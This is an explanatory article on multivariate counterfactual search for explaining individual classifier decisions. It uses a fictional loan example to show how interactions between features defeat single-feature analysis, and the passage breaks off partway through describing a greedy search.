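# Finding joint feature changes that alter a classifier's output: multivariate counterfactual search

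## Explaining a classifier's prediction by changing its input

Multivariate counterfactual search explains one prediction of a machine-learning classifier. An analyst changes several features of the input together, checks the new output, and looks for the combinations that move the output furthest or reverse the decision. The technique extends two simpler ones. The first changes a single feature and keeps the rest fixed. The second finds a counterfactual, a changed version of the input that receives a different decision.

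### Classifier, threshold and query

A classifier sorts cases into classes, for example loan applications into those to approve and those to refuse. It takes each case as a list of n features, x = (x₁, …, xₙ), which for a loan might be the applicant's income, years in the current job and the sum requested. Many classifiers first return an output f(x), a number between 0 and 1 that is the predicted probability of one class of interest. Dandl, Hofheinz and colleagues (2025) set up the problem with such a function in *counterfactuals*, a paper on their software package of the same name. The instance is the input whose prediction the analyst wants to explain.

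To turn the output into a decision, the lender picks a threshold t and approves the application when f(x) ≥ t. Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han (2020), in *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems*, argue for distinguishing the output from the decision, because the threshold reflects costs and benefits that the classifier's output does not account for. For example, a lender that charges a high interest rate may accept an applicant with a fairly high probability of default. A feature can therefore affect the output substantially without affecting the decision. If the threshold is 0.50, a change that raises the output from 0.30 to 0.45 still leaves the applicant without a loan.

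The analyst often has only black-box access, which means that she can submit an input and read the result but cannot see the formula, the learned weights or the training data. Each submission is called a query. Methods that need only queries work on any classifier. Dandl and colleagues call them model-agnostic, as opposed to model-specific methods, which exploit the structure of, say, a decision tree. In *A query-optimal algorithm for finding counterfactuals*, Blanc, Koch and colleagues (2022) assume that a query returns only the decision, 0 or 1. The analyst then cannot tell an application with a predicted probability of 0.30 from one at 0.45. In what follows, a query returns the predicted probability, so she can see partial progress towards the threshold.

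Guerrero and Rojas (2025) point out in *ACE* that many methods for finding counterfactuals need to query the classifier many times, which is resource-intensive and becomes impractical where access is limited. The number of queries is therefore a sensible measure of the resources an explanation requires.

### Changing one feature at a time

Single-feature analysis is one of the simplest ways to study a classifier with queries. Christoph Molnar describes the steps in a textbook chapter, *Ceteris Paribus Plots* ("ceteris paribus" is Latin for "other things equal"). The analyst picks one feature and lists candidate values that may replace the original one. For a numerical feature, these are usually an evenly spaced grid from the lowest to the highest value in the data; for a categorical feature, they are the categories. She puts each candidate value into the instance, leaves every other feature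 unchanged, queries the classifier, and plots the outputs against the values, with a dot marking the original instance. Then she restores the feature and moves on to the next. With K candidate values for each of n features, the analysis takes n × K queries, so a finer grid gives a smoother plot but requires more queries.

The line in such a plot is an individual conditional expectation curve, or ICE curve, a name that comes from Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2013), in *Peeking Inside the Black Box*. For feature j of the instance x it is the function

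gⱼ(v) = f(x₁, …, xⱼ₋₁, v, xⱼ₊₁, …, xₙ),

which depends on v alone, since the other n − 1 features keep the instance's values. The definition in *midr* (2025), a paper on another method for interpreting black-box models, is the same under the name "ceteris paribus curve", and an ICE plot is then a collection of these curves, one for each instance, on shared axes.

Molnar's example uses a random forest (a classifier that combines many decision trees) to predict whether a penguin with a bill 20.6 millimetres deep is female. As the bill depth falls from its true value, the predicted probability first rises slowly and then drops steeply. A single number for the effect of bill depth would not show this change in direction. The curves are still in everyday use. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026) uses them to show how a model's predicted risk for individual patients varies with one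 clinical measurement. One patient's curve follows the same direction as the population's average curve but lies below it at every value.

That average is called the partial dependence plot, and it is older than the ICE curve. Goldstein and colleagues proposed the individual curves because the average can hide what happens to individuals. They simulated 1,000 cases in which the outcome rose with a feature X₂ if another feature, X₃, was zero or above, and fell with X₂ at the same rate if X₃ was negative. When they fitted a model to the data, the partial dependence plot for X₂ showed no meaningful trend because the rising and falling cases cancelled out, but the individual curves clearly rose or fell. Molnar reports a milder case in the chapter *Individual Conditional Expectation (ICE)*. A random forest's predicted probability of cervical cancer rises from about age 50 for most women, but hardly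 changes for a few whose predicted probability was already high at a young age. Someone explaining a single prediction should therefore look at that instance's own curve.

Even that curve records one feature's movement only, so it cannot show an effect that appears when a second feature moves as well.

How much the analyst learns also depends on the candidate values she allows. A grid over the full range of the data may include inputs that rarely occur, such as Molnar's example of a winter day at 30 degrees Celsius in a model of bicycle hire. Fernández-Loría and colleagues suggest asking what the system would have decided without a piece of evidence, and replacing that evidence with a default value. If a card payment abroad triggered a fraud alert, for instance, the analyst replaces the country of the payment with the cardholder's own. Each feature then has a single candidate value, and the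 analyst chooses only which features to change.

### Counterfactuals as optimisation problems

An ICE curve shows how the output changes across the range of one feature, while a counterfactual is a point at which the decision changes. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed such points as explanations for people affected by automated decisions. In their opening example, now the standard one, a lender refused an applicant with an income of £30,000 and would have made an offer had the income been £45,000. The applicant can use this explanation without understanding the classifier.

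With only feature j free to change, the problem is to find the nearest value that reverses the decision:

minimise |v − xⱼ| over the candidate values v, subject to gⱼ(v) and f(x) lying on opposite sides of t.

(An output exactly equal to t counts as on the approval side.) On the ICE curve, the solution is the first point past the threshold as one moves away from the dot in either direction. *A Theory of the Mechanics of Information* (2025) contains the same minimisation, under the name "boundary value". White and d'Avila Garcez (2019), in *Measurable Counterfactual Local Explanations for Any Classifier*, solve it by brute force. They move the feature away from its original value in regular steps, within a range of possible values, and query the classifier at each step while holding the other features constant. For one person with a predicted diabetes probability of 0.72, their report lists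 three solutions, one each for glucose, body mass index and age. They acknowledge that the problem can have no solution, because some features never change the classification however far they are moved.

Nothing in the idea of a counterfactual restricts it to one feature. White and d'Avila Garcez imagine a Mr Jones, whose bank turns him down on a salary of $32,000. A salary of $35,000 would have got him the loan, but so would $33,000 together with more than five years in his job. The second answer is a joint change, a change of two or more features made together. In the general problem the analyst searches over whole inputs x′ instead of values of one feature, and she needs some measure d(x, x′) of how far the changed version lies from the instance:

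minimise d(x, x′) over x′, subject to f(x′) and f(x) lying on opposite sides of t.

Wachter and colleagues fold the condition into the objective. They minimise

λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′),

where y′ is the output they want. The first term penalises missing that target, the second penalises straying from the instance, and they raise the weight λ until the output comes close enough to y′. For d they recommend adding up the absolute changes in all features, after dividing each by the feature's median absolute deviation, a measure of how widely the feature varies in the data. A large change then costs little in a feature that varies a lot anyway. Sums of absolute changes also tend to favour solutions in which most features do not move at all.

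The choice of distance d can change which features a counterfactual alters, even when the classifier and the input stay the same. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grade average and entrance-exam score, then looked for changes that would bring a student's prediction to the average. One student had a grade average of 3.1 and an exam score of 39.0. With plain squared differences as the distance, the search lowered the grade average to 1.5 and the exam score to 38.4. With the recommended distance, it lowered only the exam score, to 34.0.

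Their second experiment used a network that predicts the risk of diabetes, with a target score of 0.5. For two women the counterfactual changed only the insulin level, while for a third it changed both insulin and plasma glucose. A single change might also have been enough for the third woman, because the result shows only that the closest version of her that the optimiser found, by that measure of distance, differed in two features.

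To ask how many features have to change, one must count them. Blanc and colleagues do so directly:

minimise the number of features j with x′ⱼ ≠ xⱼ, over x′, subject to f(x′) and f(x) lying on opposite sides of t.

Dandl and colleagues measure "sparsity" with the same count. It is one of several properties they want in a counterfactual, along with closeness to the instance and resemblance to real data. The count ignores the size of each change, so a £1 rise in income counts the same as a £100,000 rise. If every feature is yes/no, the count equals the total size of the changes, because each change has size 1.

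A solution to the counting problem is a smallest set of changes, so no set with fewer changes reverses the decision. Fernández-Loría and colleagues require only that an explanation be subset-minimal, meaning that no proper subset of its changes reverses the decision. Every smallest set is subset-minimal, but Blanc and colleagues observe that a subset-minimal set need not be smallest. For example, an applicant might succeed with three changes and fail with only some of them, even though a different pair of changes would also have been enough.

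Attribution methods instead estimate how much each feature contributed to the output. LIME fits a simple linear model to the classifier's outputs on artificial inputs, giving most weight to those near the instance, and reports the model's coefficients. SHAP builds on Shapley values from game theory. As Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) describe in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, it fixes different subsets of the instance's features, averages the output over the rest, and credits each feature with a weighted sum of the differences it makes when it joins a subset. Fernández-Loría and colleagues give the example of a credit refusal in which income and loan amount have the largest weights. The applicant cannot tell from these weights whether changing either one, or both together, would be enough to reverse the refusal.

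### The loan example

Credit decisions are the standard example in this field, and the question of how to explain them has also come before the courts. A mobile telephone operator in Austria refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that the customer was entitled to an explanation they could understand and challenge, according to *Automated credit assessment* (2025), its press release on the judgment. The Court added that it could be appropriate to tell a person to what extent a change in their personal data would have led to a different result.

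The fictional lender in the following example uses a classifier with five yes/no features. Each is 0 if the application stays as it is and 1 if the applicant makes the change:

- A: supply proof of income
- B: name a guarantor
- C: show longer employment
- D: ask for a larger loan
- E: give a new phone number

The predicted probability of approval is

f = 0.30 + 0.10C − 0.10D + 0.50AB,

and the decision threshold is t = 0.50. The instance is the application as it stands, with all five features at 0 and an output of 0.30, so the lender refuses it. The product AB equals 1 when the applicant makes both changes and 0 otherwise. E does not appear in the formula at all.

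| Changes to the application | Output | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | Refuse |
| A | 0.30 | Refuse |
| B | 0.30 | Refuse |
| C | 0.40 | Refuse |
| D | 0.20 | Refuse |
| E | 0.30 | Refuse |
| A and B together | 0.80 | Approve |

Each feature has one candidate value, so its ICE curve has only two points; the one for C goes from 0.30 to 0.40. Five yes/no features allow 2⁵ = 32 versions of the application, few enough to query them all. With thirty such features there would be more than a billion, and the analyst would have to choose which combinations to try. She also can't use the formula, so she can only submit a version of the application and read the number that comes back.

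## When changing one feature at a time misses the effect

In the loan example, single-feature analysis takes six queries, and all six end in a refusal. Of the 32 possible versions, the lender would approve only the eight with both proof of income (A) and a guarantor (B), and the analysis tries none of them. An analyst who stopped here would report that longer employment (C) helps a little and that A and B have no effect.

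AND rules of this kind are the clearest case where changing one feature at a time misses the effect. Single-feature changes can also miss it when two features are redundant, when they reverse each other's effect, or when their effects add up to change the decision without any interaction.

### AND rules and the pairwise interaction

Under an AND rule, the output rises only if two conditions hold together. With everything else as in the original application, A and B give these outputs:

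| | No guarantor | Guarantor (B) |
|---|---|---|
| No proof of income | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Proof of income (A) | 0.30 | 0.80 |

Write f(none) for the output of the instance, f(A) and f(B) for the outputs after one change, and f(AB) for the output after both. On its own, A moves the output by f(A) − f(none), and B moves it by f(B) − f(none). The joint change moves it by f(AB) − f(none). Subtracting the two separate effects from the joint effect leaves the pairwise interaction:

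I(A, B) = f(AB) − f(A) − f(B) + f(none).

For the loan example this is 0.80 − 0.30 − 0.30 + 0.30 = 0.50, so the entire rise comes from the interaction. For A and C it is 0.40 − 0.30 − 0.40 + 0.30 = 0, because longer employment adds 0.10 whether or not the applicant proves her income.

Grouping the same four terms as [f(AB) − f(B)] − [f(A) − f(none)] gives the effect of A for an applicant with a guarantor (0.50) minus its effect for an applicant without one (0). Single-feature analysis measures only A's effect without a guarantor, because the instance has none.

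Ballester-Ripoll and Leonelli (2024) give a similar medical example in *Global Sensitivity Analysis of Uncertain Parameters in Bayesian Networks*. A Bayesian network is a graph of variables with a table of probabilities for each, and theirs has two medical tests and a disease. They varied the probability that each test is positive and recorded the probability that a person has the disease. The slopes at the original values were only 0.015 and 0.060, so raising the probability of a positive first test by 0.10 changes the probability of disease by about 0.0015. When they raised both probabilities together, the probability of disease rose steeply. The inputs here are settings of the network rather than features of a patient, but the arithmetic is the same. They concede that the example is trivial because anyone could spot the joint effect in the network's tables, but an analyst with black-box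 access has no such tables.

### OR rules and redundant features

Suppose another lender approves anyone who has a guarantor or owns a house, and a successful applicant has both. To find out what the approval depends on, the analyst removes features and checks whether the output falls.

| | House kept | House removed |
|---|---|---|
| Guarantor kept | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Guarantor removed | 0.80 | 0.30 |

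Removing either feature alone leaves the output at 0.80, so both look irrelevant, but removing both lowers it to 0.30 and the applicant fails. The interaction between the two removals is 0.30 − 0.80 − 0.80 + 0.80 = −0.50. Something similar can happen when two features carry nearly the same information, such as income and tax paid, and the classifier can rely on either.

Whether single-feature analysis misses an effect depends on the instance as well as the classifier. If this applicant had a guarantor but no house, removing the guarantor would cut the output from 0.80 to 0.30. In the loan example, if an applicant has supplied both A and B, withdrawing either one lowers the output from 0.80 to 0.30, and single-feature analysis finds both changes. Each of these tables has three equal outputs and one that differs, and the analysis fails only for the instance that differs in both features from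 the one with the different output.

### XOR rules

An XOR ("exclusive or") rule raises the output when exactly one of two conditions holds. Say that a classifier gives 0.80 to applicants who tick one of two boxes on a form, and 0.30 to those who tick both or neither:

| | Second box empty | Second box ticked |
|---|---|---|
| First box empty | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| First box ticked | 0.80 | 0.30 |

Starting from an empty form, the analyst finds two single changes that each reverse the decision, so she does not overlook either feature. But testing them one at a time doesn't show her that each change undoes the other. An applicant who hears about both and ticks both boxes to be safe is refused again. The interaction is 0.30 − 0.80 − 0.80 + 0.30 = −1.00, twice the size of either separate effect.

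If half of all applicants tick the second box, the partial dependence plot for the first is flat at 0.55.

### Accumulation without interaction

A decision can also need two changes when the features do not interact. Here each change adds 0.12 to an output of 0.30, and the threshold is 0.50 as before:

| | Second change not made | Second change made |
|---|---|---|
| First change not made | 0.30 | 0.42 |
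| First change made | 0.42 | 0.54 |

The interaction is 0.54 − 0.42 − 0.42 + 0.30 = 0, so the two effects on the output are additive. Neither change crosses the threshold alone, but together they do. An analyst who sees the outputs can predict this by adding the two effects and confirm it with one more query. If she sees only the decisions, she gets three refusals and one approval, as she would under an AND rule, so she cannot tell additive effects with a threshold from an AND rule. With the decisions coded as 0 and 1, the interaction formula gives 1 in both cases, although in the additive case the interaction comes only from the threshold.

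The measured interaction also depends on the scale of the output. Logistic regression, a standard method in credit scoring, adds up weighted features to get the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), then converts the sum into a probability p. If two changes each raise the probability from 0.30 to 0.42, together they raise it to 0.55. The formula then gives an interaction of about 0.01, even though the features contribute independently to the log-odds. A small non-zero value is therefore weak evidence of an AND-like rule.

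### How much of the input space the method covers

Outside machine learning, the same dispute belongs to sensitivity analysis, the study of how the output of a mathematical model depends on its inputs. Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues (2017), in *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False*, make a geometric case against changing one input at a time. Let each of n inputs range from 0 to 1, so that all possible combinations fill a cube with sides of length 1, and start at the centre. Moving one input to its limit takes the analyst ½ away from the centre, to the middle of a face. All such points lie inside or on a ball of radius ½, and the ball fills this share of the cube:

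πⁿᐟ² / (2ⁿ Γ(n/2 + 1)),

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. The share is about 0.79 in two dimensions, 0.52 in three and 0.0025 in ten. It shrinks because the corners move away: a corner is √n/2 from the centre, which in ten dimensions is about 1.58, while the faces stay at ½. The corners are the places where many inputs differ from their starting values at once.

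Even the ball overstates how much of the space single-feature analysis covers. The analysis visits only points on n lines through the centre, which Saltelli and colleagues call a "hypercross", and lines have no volume. With n yes/no features, it visits n + 1 of the 2ⁿ possible versions of the input, which is 6 of 32 in the loan example and 11 of 1,024 for ten features.

This argument is about where the queries fall, so it applies to every model, including those without interactions. If the output is additive, the analyst can calculate it at every corner from the lines, and querying the empty space would add no information. Low coverage alone is not an objection either, because any finite number of queries covers zero volume, even in a joint search. Changing one feature at a time suffices if the outputs at the tested points are enough to predict those at the untested ones, but the analyst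 can't tell from the geometry whether this is true of a given classifier.

Saltelli and colleagues also reviewed how modellers work in practice. They took the twenty most-cited papers on sensitivity analysis in each of 19 fields, all from 2012 to 2017, and kept 280 after removing overlaps and unsuitable papers. Of these, 34% changed one input at a time, 41% used methods that vary inputs together or from many starting points, and 25% had an unclear method or no sensitivity analysis. A summary table in the same paper lists only the first two kinds of method and divides them 42% to 58%. Only 7% of the models were clearly linear, the case in which the reviewers accept one-at-a-time analysis as adequate. About a third of the papers could therefore have missed an interaction, but because the reviewers classified methods without rerunning the models, it is unknown how many did. The word "false"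 in the title is stronger than the evidence supports.

They recommend global sensitivity analysis. In the usual distinction, repeated in *Global sensitivity analysis workflows and rankings* (2025), a local analysis studies variations around one point, while a global analysis covers the full range of all the inputs. Someone explaining a single refusal has a local question, and a ranking of features over all possible applicants would not answer it. But a local analysis can change several inputs at once. In *Sensitivity analysis methods in the biomedical sciences*, Qian and Mahdi (2020) describe a "multi-way" analysis that keeps a single starting point and changes two or more inputs together, which is much closer to what the refused applicant needs.

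### How explanation methods dealt with it

*Explanation of Prediction Models with ExplainPrediction* (Robnik-Šikonja, 2018) describes two methods, one that has this problem and one that addresses it. The first, EXPLAIN, hides one feature at a time and records how the predicted probability changes. To hide a feature, it substitutes each possible value and averages the outputs, giving more weight to common values. For the refused loan application, hiding A averages 0.30 and 0.30, so A scores 0, and so does B. Robnik-Šikonja names OR rules and redundant features as the cases that EXPLAIN cannot detect.

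It does detect XOR. In his example, a perfect classifier computes whether an odd number of three yes/no features equal 1, and gives the correct class a probability of 1. Hiding any one of the three lowers that probability to 0.5, while hiding an irrelevant fourth feature leaves it at 1.

IME, the successor to EXPLAIN, considers every subset of features, which takes 2ⁿ steps for n features. Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010), in *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory*, made this practical by sampling. The resulting contributions are Shapley values, as in SHAP. If yes and no are equally common for every feature, A and B each receive about −0.06 in the loan example, so both now count as reasons for the refusal. Like other attribution scores, these values do not show that the applicant needs both changes. How to divide credit between features that work only together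 is a separate question.

Cortez and Embrechts, in *Opening Black Box Data Mining Models Using Sensitivity Analysis*, compared varying one input at a time with varying all inputs together. They built two artificial functions of three inputs, in which x₁ matters most, x₂ less and x₃ not at all. One function adds the effects of x₁ and x₂, and the other multiplies them. They trained neural networks to predict either the function's value or which of three classes it fell into, then ranked the inputs by three measures of sensitivity. Varying all three inputs together gave the right ranking in 14 of 18 cases, while varying one at a time gave it in 6, all with numerical predictions.

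The comparison is less clear-cut than these totals suggest. The joint version also used twelve levels per input, while the one-at-a-time version used six. For one set of class predictions, the joint version assigned between 0.2 and 0.3 of the total importance to x₃, which has no effect. The one-at-a-time version also failed on the additive function when the output was a class. Inputs don't interact in an additive function, so that failure might come from cutting a smooth output into classes, for the same reason that a threshold makes accumulation look like an AND rule.

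Cortez and Embrechts also faced too many combinations to test. Varying all 11 inputs of a wine-quality model together, at six levels each, would have taken 6¹¹ queries, or about 363 million. They first varied each input alone, found that sulphates had the largest effect, and then varied sulphates with each of the other inputs in turn; alcohol and pH ranked highest. This shortcut works only if at least one member of an important pair has a large effect when varied alone. In the loan example, it would start from C or D and never reach the pair A and B. Greedy search can stall on an AND rule for the same reason. Their later paper, *Using sensitivity analysis and visualization techniques to open black box data mining*, added a colour-coded matrix of the importance of pairs of inputs.

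CLEAR, the method of White and d'Avila Garcez, mixes the two approaches. Its regression equation can include interaction terms, such as insulin multiplied by age in their diabetes report. But CLEAR checks the equation only against counterfactuals from its single-feature searches, so the check provides little evidence about joint changes. For the loan application, those searches would find no counterfactuals, so CLEAR would have nothing to check the equation against. White and d'Avila Garcez list counterfactuals with several changed features as a possible extension.

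### Responsiveness scores

*Feature Responsiveness Scores* (Cheon, Wernerfelt and colleagues, 2025) deliberately limits each intervention to one feature. It scores each feature by the proportion of feasible changes to it that would reverse a refusal. If an applicant could change her number of existing loans in three ways and two of them would lead to approval, that feature scores 2/3. The method also includes changes that follow automatically from an intervention, such as the increase in an applicant's age when her account history gets longer.

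The scores therefore also miss joint effects, as Cheon and colleagues point out. If every feature scores zero, either no feasible change would reverse the refusal or only a joint change would. In the loan example, all five features score zero although a joint change would work. An applicant with no way to succeed would also get five zeros, and only a search over combinations can distinguish the two cases.

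They ran that search on three public credit datasets, with features coarse enough to enumerate and constraints such as keeping age fixed. In a home-equity credit dataset, a logistic regression refused 56.1% of applicants. Of those refused, 41.0% could succeed by changing one feature, 36.8% only by changing two or more, and 22.2% not at all. Across the three datasets and three types of classifier, the share who needed a joint change ranged from 6.6% to 37.0%.

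These figures include cases that don't involve AND rules. A logistic regression without interaction terms adds up the contributions of its features, so the 36.8% must come mostly from accumulation, or from constraints that tie features together. Either way, no single change would get the applicant her loan. But accumulation is far easier for an analyst to find, because the features' separate effects already point towards the answer.

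### When one feature at a time is enough

Single-feature analysis loses nothing if the output is additive, meaning that it is a sum of terms that each depend on one feature. The analyst can then reconstruct the output for any changed version x′ from the ICE curves gⱼ:

f(x′) = f(x) + Σⱼ [gⱼ(x′ⱼ) − f(x)].

If the classifier's output is additive, an analyst can find the highest output by choosing the best value of each feature separately. The effects need not be linear, as long as she has measured them at all the candidate values. She still has to add them up, because changes that each fail to reverse the decision may reverse it together. The same method works for a logistic regression once she converts the outputs to log-odds. She may be able to tell whether the output is additive if she knows how the lender built the classifier, but a few queries to a black box cannot prove it.

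She can also stop if one change reverses the decision and her only goal is to minimize the number of changes, since no counterfactual can have fewer than one. But the single change may not be the easiest for the applicant. Mr Jones might prefer the smaller rise in salary, even though it also requires more years in his job.

When no single change succeeds, whether an analyst can conclude that a joint change is needed depends on the grid of values tested. Cheon and colleagues found an applicant using 99% of her available credit who would succeed by reducing this to below 50.4%, or to between 65.1% and 67.7%, but not to a value between those two ranges. A grid in steps of five percentage points would skip the upper range. If that had been the only range that worked, the analyst would have searched for a joint change that the applicant did not need.

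### Cheap warning tests

The most direct test is to try all pairs. With yes/no features this takes n(n − 1)/2 queries on top of the single changes: 10 for the loan example and 435 for thirty features. In the loan example only the pair AB has a non-zero interaction, and the same query shows that changing both features reverses the refusal. With K candidate values per feature, each pair takes up to K² queries, so the wine model would need up to 1,980, far fewer than the 363 million needed to try every combination.

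The changes tested must be as large as those the applicant could really make. Qian and Mahdi illustrate their methods with the function Y = X₁² + X₂X₃ + X₄, whose inputs range from 0 to 1, and start with every input at 0.1. Raising X₂ or X₃ by 10% increases Y by 0.83%, and raising both increases it by 1.75%, barely more than the sum, so an analyst who tested only small changes would dismiss the interaction. Raising either input to 1 adds 0.09 to Y, but raising both to 1 adds 0.99.

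All pairs will also miss a rule that needs three changes at once, because every single change and every pair then gives the original output. A second test, the Morris method, can pick up such rules. It measures the effect of one feature from several starting points. With the inputs rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the "elementary effect" of feature i is

EEᵢ = [f(x₁, …, xᵢ + Δ, …, xₙ) − f(x₁, …, xᵢ, …, xₙ)] / Δ,

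where Δ is the size of the step. Each run starts at a random point and changes every feature once, in random order and without undoing earlier changes, so n + 1 queries give one elementary effect per feature. After several runs the analyst computes the mean absolute effect μ* and the standard deviation σ for each feature. In the loan example, taking the starting points from the 32 versions of the application and averaging over all of them gives:

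| Feature | Effect from the instance | μ* | σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| B | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |
| D | −0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |
| E | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Changing A or B alone has no effect at the instance, but these two features have the largest effects on average. Qian and Mahdi warn that a high σ can come from either an interaction or a curved effect, and that it does not identify the partner feature. In their function, X₁ has the highest σ, 0.58, although it interacts with no other feature. The loan example uses yes/no features, whose effects cannot be curved because they have only two values, so a non-zero σ there must mean an interaction. The analyst can then test only pairs of flagged features, and here there is just one such pair.

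Ten runs with thirty features take 310 queries, while querying the instance, every single change and every pair takes 466. The runs will miss the effect of A only if B is absent every time A changes, which has a probability of 1 in 1,024 over ten runs. The chance of missing an effect rises quickly for longer rules. Under an AND rule with ten features, changing one of them has an effect only when the other nine are all present, which is true of 1 in 512 random starting points.

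## Finding the lowest and highest outputs for each number of changes

Testing all pairs or running the Morris method can reveal that features interact, but neither shows how high the output can go or how many changes a refused applicant would need. To find out, an analyst can search for the lowest and highest outputs reachable with one change, then with two, and so on, and plot them against the number of changes. Single-feature analysis gives only the points for one change.

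### Which changes to allow

Before searching, the analyst decides which features may change, and this choice affects which counterfactuals the search finds. *ViCE* (Gomez, Holter and colleagues, 2020) presents an interactive tool that lets the user lock any feature an applicant cannot alter. The researchers tried it on a homeowner who wanted a credit line and had a 29% predicted probability of being a good risk. They first locked an external credit score, because applicants cannot change it directly. The tool then proposed a large increase in the number of satisfactory accounts, a much longer time since the last missed payment, and slightly more credit inquiries. When they also locked the features that improve only with time, the tool found no counterfactual. When they unlocked the credit score, it proposed a large change in the score.

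Each feature also needs a list of candidate values. An evenly spaced grid works well for a single ICE curve, but in a joint search it soon gives too many combinations, as it did for the wine-quality model. Coarser bins reduce the number of combinations. Gomez and colleagues fit a normal distribution to each feature and divide its range into ten bins. The middle eight cover four standard deviations, and the outer two contain the more extreme values.

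The shortest list has one entry, a reference value like the defaults that Fernández-Loría and colleagues use. For a loan applicant, this could be the average among successful applicants. For a text, the natural reference is zero, meaning the word does not occur.

The entry can instead come from another instance that received the decision the analyst is interested in. *Counterfactual Visual Explanations* (Goyal, Wu and colleagues, 2019) does this with photographs of birds, replacing parts of one photograph with parts of a photograph of another species until the classifier's answer switches to that species. *Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning on Multivariate Time Series Data* (2020) applies the idea to sets of measurements recorded over time. With values from such an instance, a counterfactual must exist, because changing every feature turns the first instance into the second.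 Reference values guarantee a counterfactual only if the classifier assigns the complete reference case to the other class, and a grid does not guarantee one. Whichever list she uses, the analyst must check separately whether the resulting combinations are plausible.

She also chooses whether to record probabilities or log-odds. Log-odds rise whenever the probability rises, so both scales rank the candidate changes in the same order and a search finds the same sets. But a rise in probability from 0.9990 to 0.9999 looks negligible, while the log-odds rise from 6.9 to 9.2. If the system rounds probabilities to two decimals, it returns 1.00 for both, and converting to log-odds afterwards cannot restore the difference.

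### The maximum and minimum output curves

Suppose the analyst may change up to k features of the instance x, each to one of its candidate values. The maximum output curve M(k) is the highest output she can reach in this way, and the minimum output curve m(k) is the lowest:

M(k) = max f(x′) and m(k) = min f(x′), over all versions x′ with at most k changed features.

These names are descriptive labels and not the title of an established method, although several methods compute parts of the curves. The loan example has only 32 versions, so the analyst can work out both curves exactly:

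| k | M(k) | Changes that reach it | m(k) | Changes that reach it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | None | 0.30 | None |
| 1 | 0.40 | C | 0.20 | D |
| 2 | 0.80 | A, B | 0.20 | D |
| 3 | 0.90 | A, B, C | 0.20 | D |
| 4 | 0.90 | A, B, C | 0.20 | D |
| 5 | 0.90 | A, B, C | 0.20 | D |

As k grows, M never falls and m never rises, because every version with at most k changes is also a version with at most k + 1. *No silver bullet* contains the same observation about decisions. If the decision can change once certain features are free to take any value, it can still change when more features are freed. M could fall if exactly k changes were required. An applicant who had to make exactly five changes would end up at 0.80, below the 0.90 that she gets from A, B and C, because asking for a larger loan (D) counts against her.

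Both curves start at the instance's own output when k = 0. Single-feature analysis gives the values at k = 1, here 0.20 and 0.40, but none for larger k.

For a refused applicant, the size of the smallest counterfactual is the smallest k at which M(k) reaches the decision threshold. One change can raise her output to at most 0.40 and two can raise it to 0.80, so she needs two changes if the threshold is 0.50. For an approved applicant, the size is the smallest k at which m(k) drops below the threshold. The same curves can be used for any other threshold. The refused applicant would need one change at 0.35 and three at 0.85, and no combination of changes would be enough at 0.95.

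Sun, Wang and Rudin (2024) use only this crossing point in *Improving Decision Sparsity*. Their Sparse Explanation Value is the smallest number of features one must set to a reference value to reverse the decision. They picture the possible versions as the corners of a hypercube with one dimension per feature, and look for the shortest path along its edges from the instance to a corner with the other decision. If the reference in the loan example is an applicant who has made all five changes, the value is 2.

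The number depends heavily on the reference. For one applicant in a credit dataset, Sun and colleagues had to change three features when they used the population average as the reference, but only two when they let the reference shift. They point out that the number tends to be low when the reference is far from the instance. This can lead to odd advice, such as telling a 21-year-old to extend her credit history from 3 years to 15.

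Unlike the crossing point alone, the curve can also show that features interact. If the output is additive, the k-th step of M is the k-th largest gain from changing a single feature, so the steps never increase. In the loan example, the steps are 0.10, 0.40 and 0.10. The second is larger than the first, so some features must interact.

Like the pairwise interaction, this test depends on the scale of the output. If three changes each add 1 to the log-odds, an applicant who starts from a probability of 0.05 moves to 0.13, then 0.28, then 0.51. The steps in probability grow even though the changes don't interact on the log-odds scale. In the loan example, the steps in log-odds are 0.44, 1.79 and 0.81, so the second is still the largest.

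### Why a ranking of features cannot replace the curves

The best set of changes of one size need not contain the best smaller set. In the loan example, C is the best single change, but the best pair is A and B.

In this respect, M and m differ from the insertion and deletion curves that researchers use to evaluate attribution methods. To draw one, they rank the features by importance, add or remove them in that order, and plot the output after each step. *Interpretation of microbiota-based diagnostics by explaining individual classifier decisions* uses a version for classifiers that diagnose patients from their microbes, removing the least important features first and tracking the predicted probability. Each point on such a curve is the output after adding or removing the first k features of a single ranking. In the loan example, no ranking can match M at both k = 1 and k = 2, because it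 would have to begin with C to match the first and with A and B to match the second.

*For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) gives a monotonicity condition under which one ranking yields the best subset at every size. The condition holds whenever the output is additive, so a ranking is safest where a joint search is least needed.

Evaluators usually reduce an insertion curve to the area under it. *AttributionLab* (2023) shows that even a perfect ranking can give an area below 1. In its test images, the output rises linearly as the relevant pixels are added one at a time, then stays at 1.0, so the area depends on how many relevant pixels there are. The area under M would be a poor summary for someone explaining a refusal, because it doesn't show how many changes the applicant needs to succeed.

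### Greedy search

To compute the exact curves, the analyst has to query every combination. Ramon, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Explanation Algorithms for Behavioral and Textual Data*, timed a search of this kind. Their classifier predicted people's gender from the films they had watched. One user had watched 34 films, and reversing the prediction meant removing six of them. The search tested single films first, then pairs, and so on, and took 116.92 minutes. With 34 films there are

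34! / (28! × 6!) = 1,344,904

sets of six, and 1,676,115 sets of between one and six. For another user, who had watched 151 films, the program ran out of memory after the sets of four, of which there are more than 20 million.

Greedy search avoids this by building up a single set. To approximate the maximum output curve, the analyst follows these steps:

1. Query the instance x, record its output as H(0), and take x as the current version.
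2. For every feature that still has its original value, put each of its candidate values into the current version and query the result.
3. Make the change that gives the highest output, even if this is no higher than before. If several changes tie, take the first on the list.
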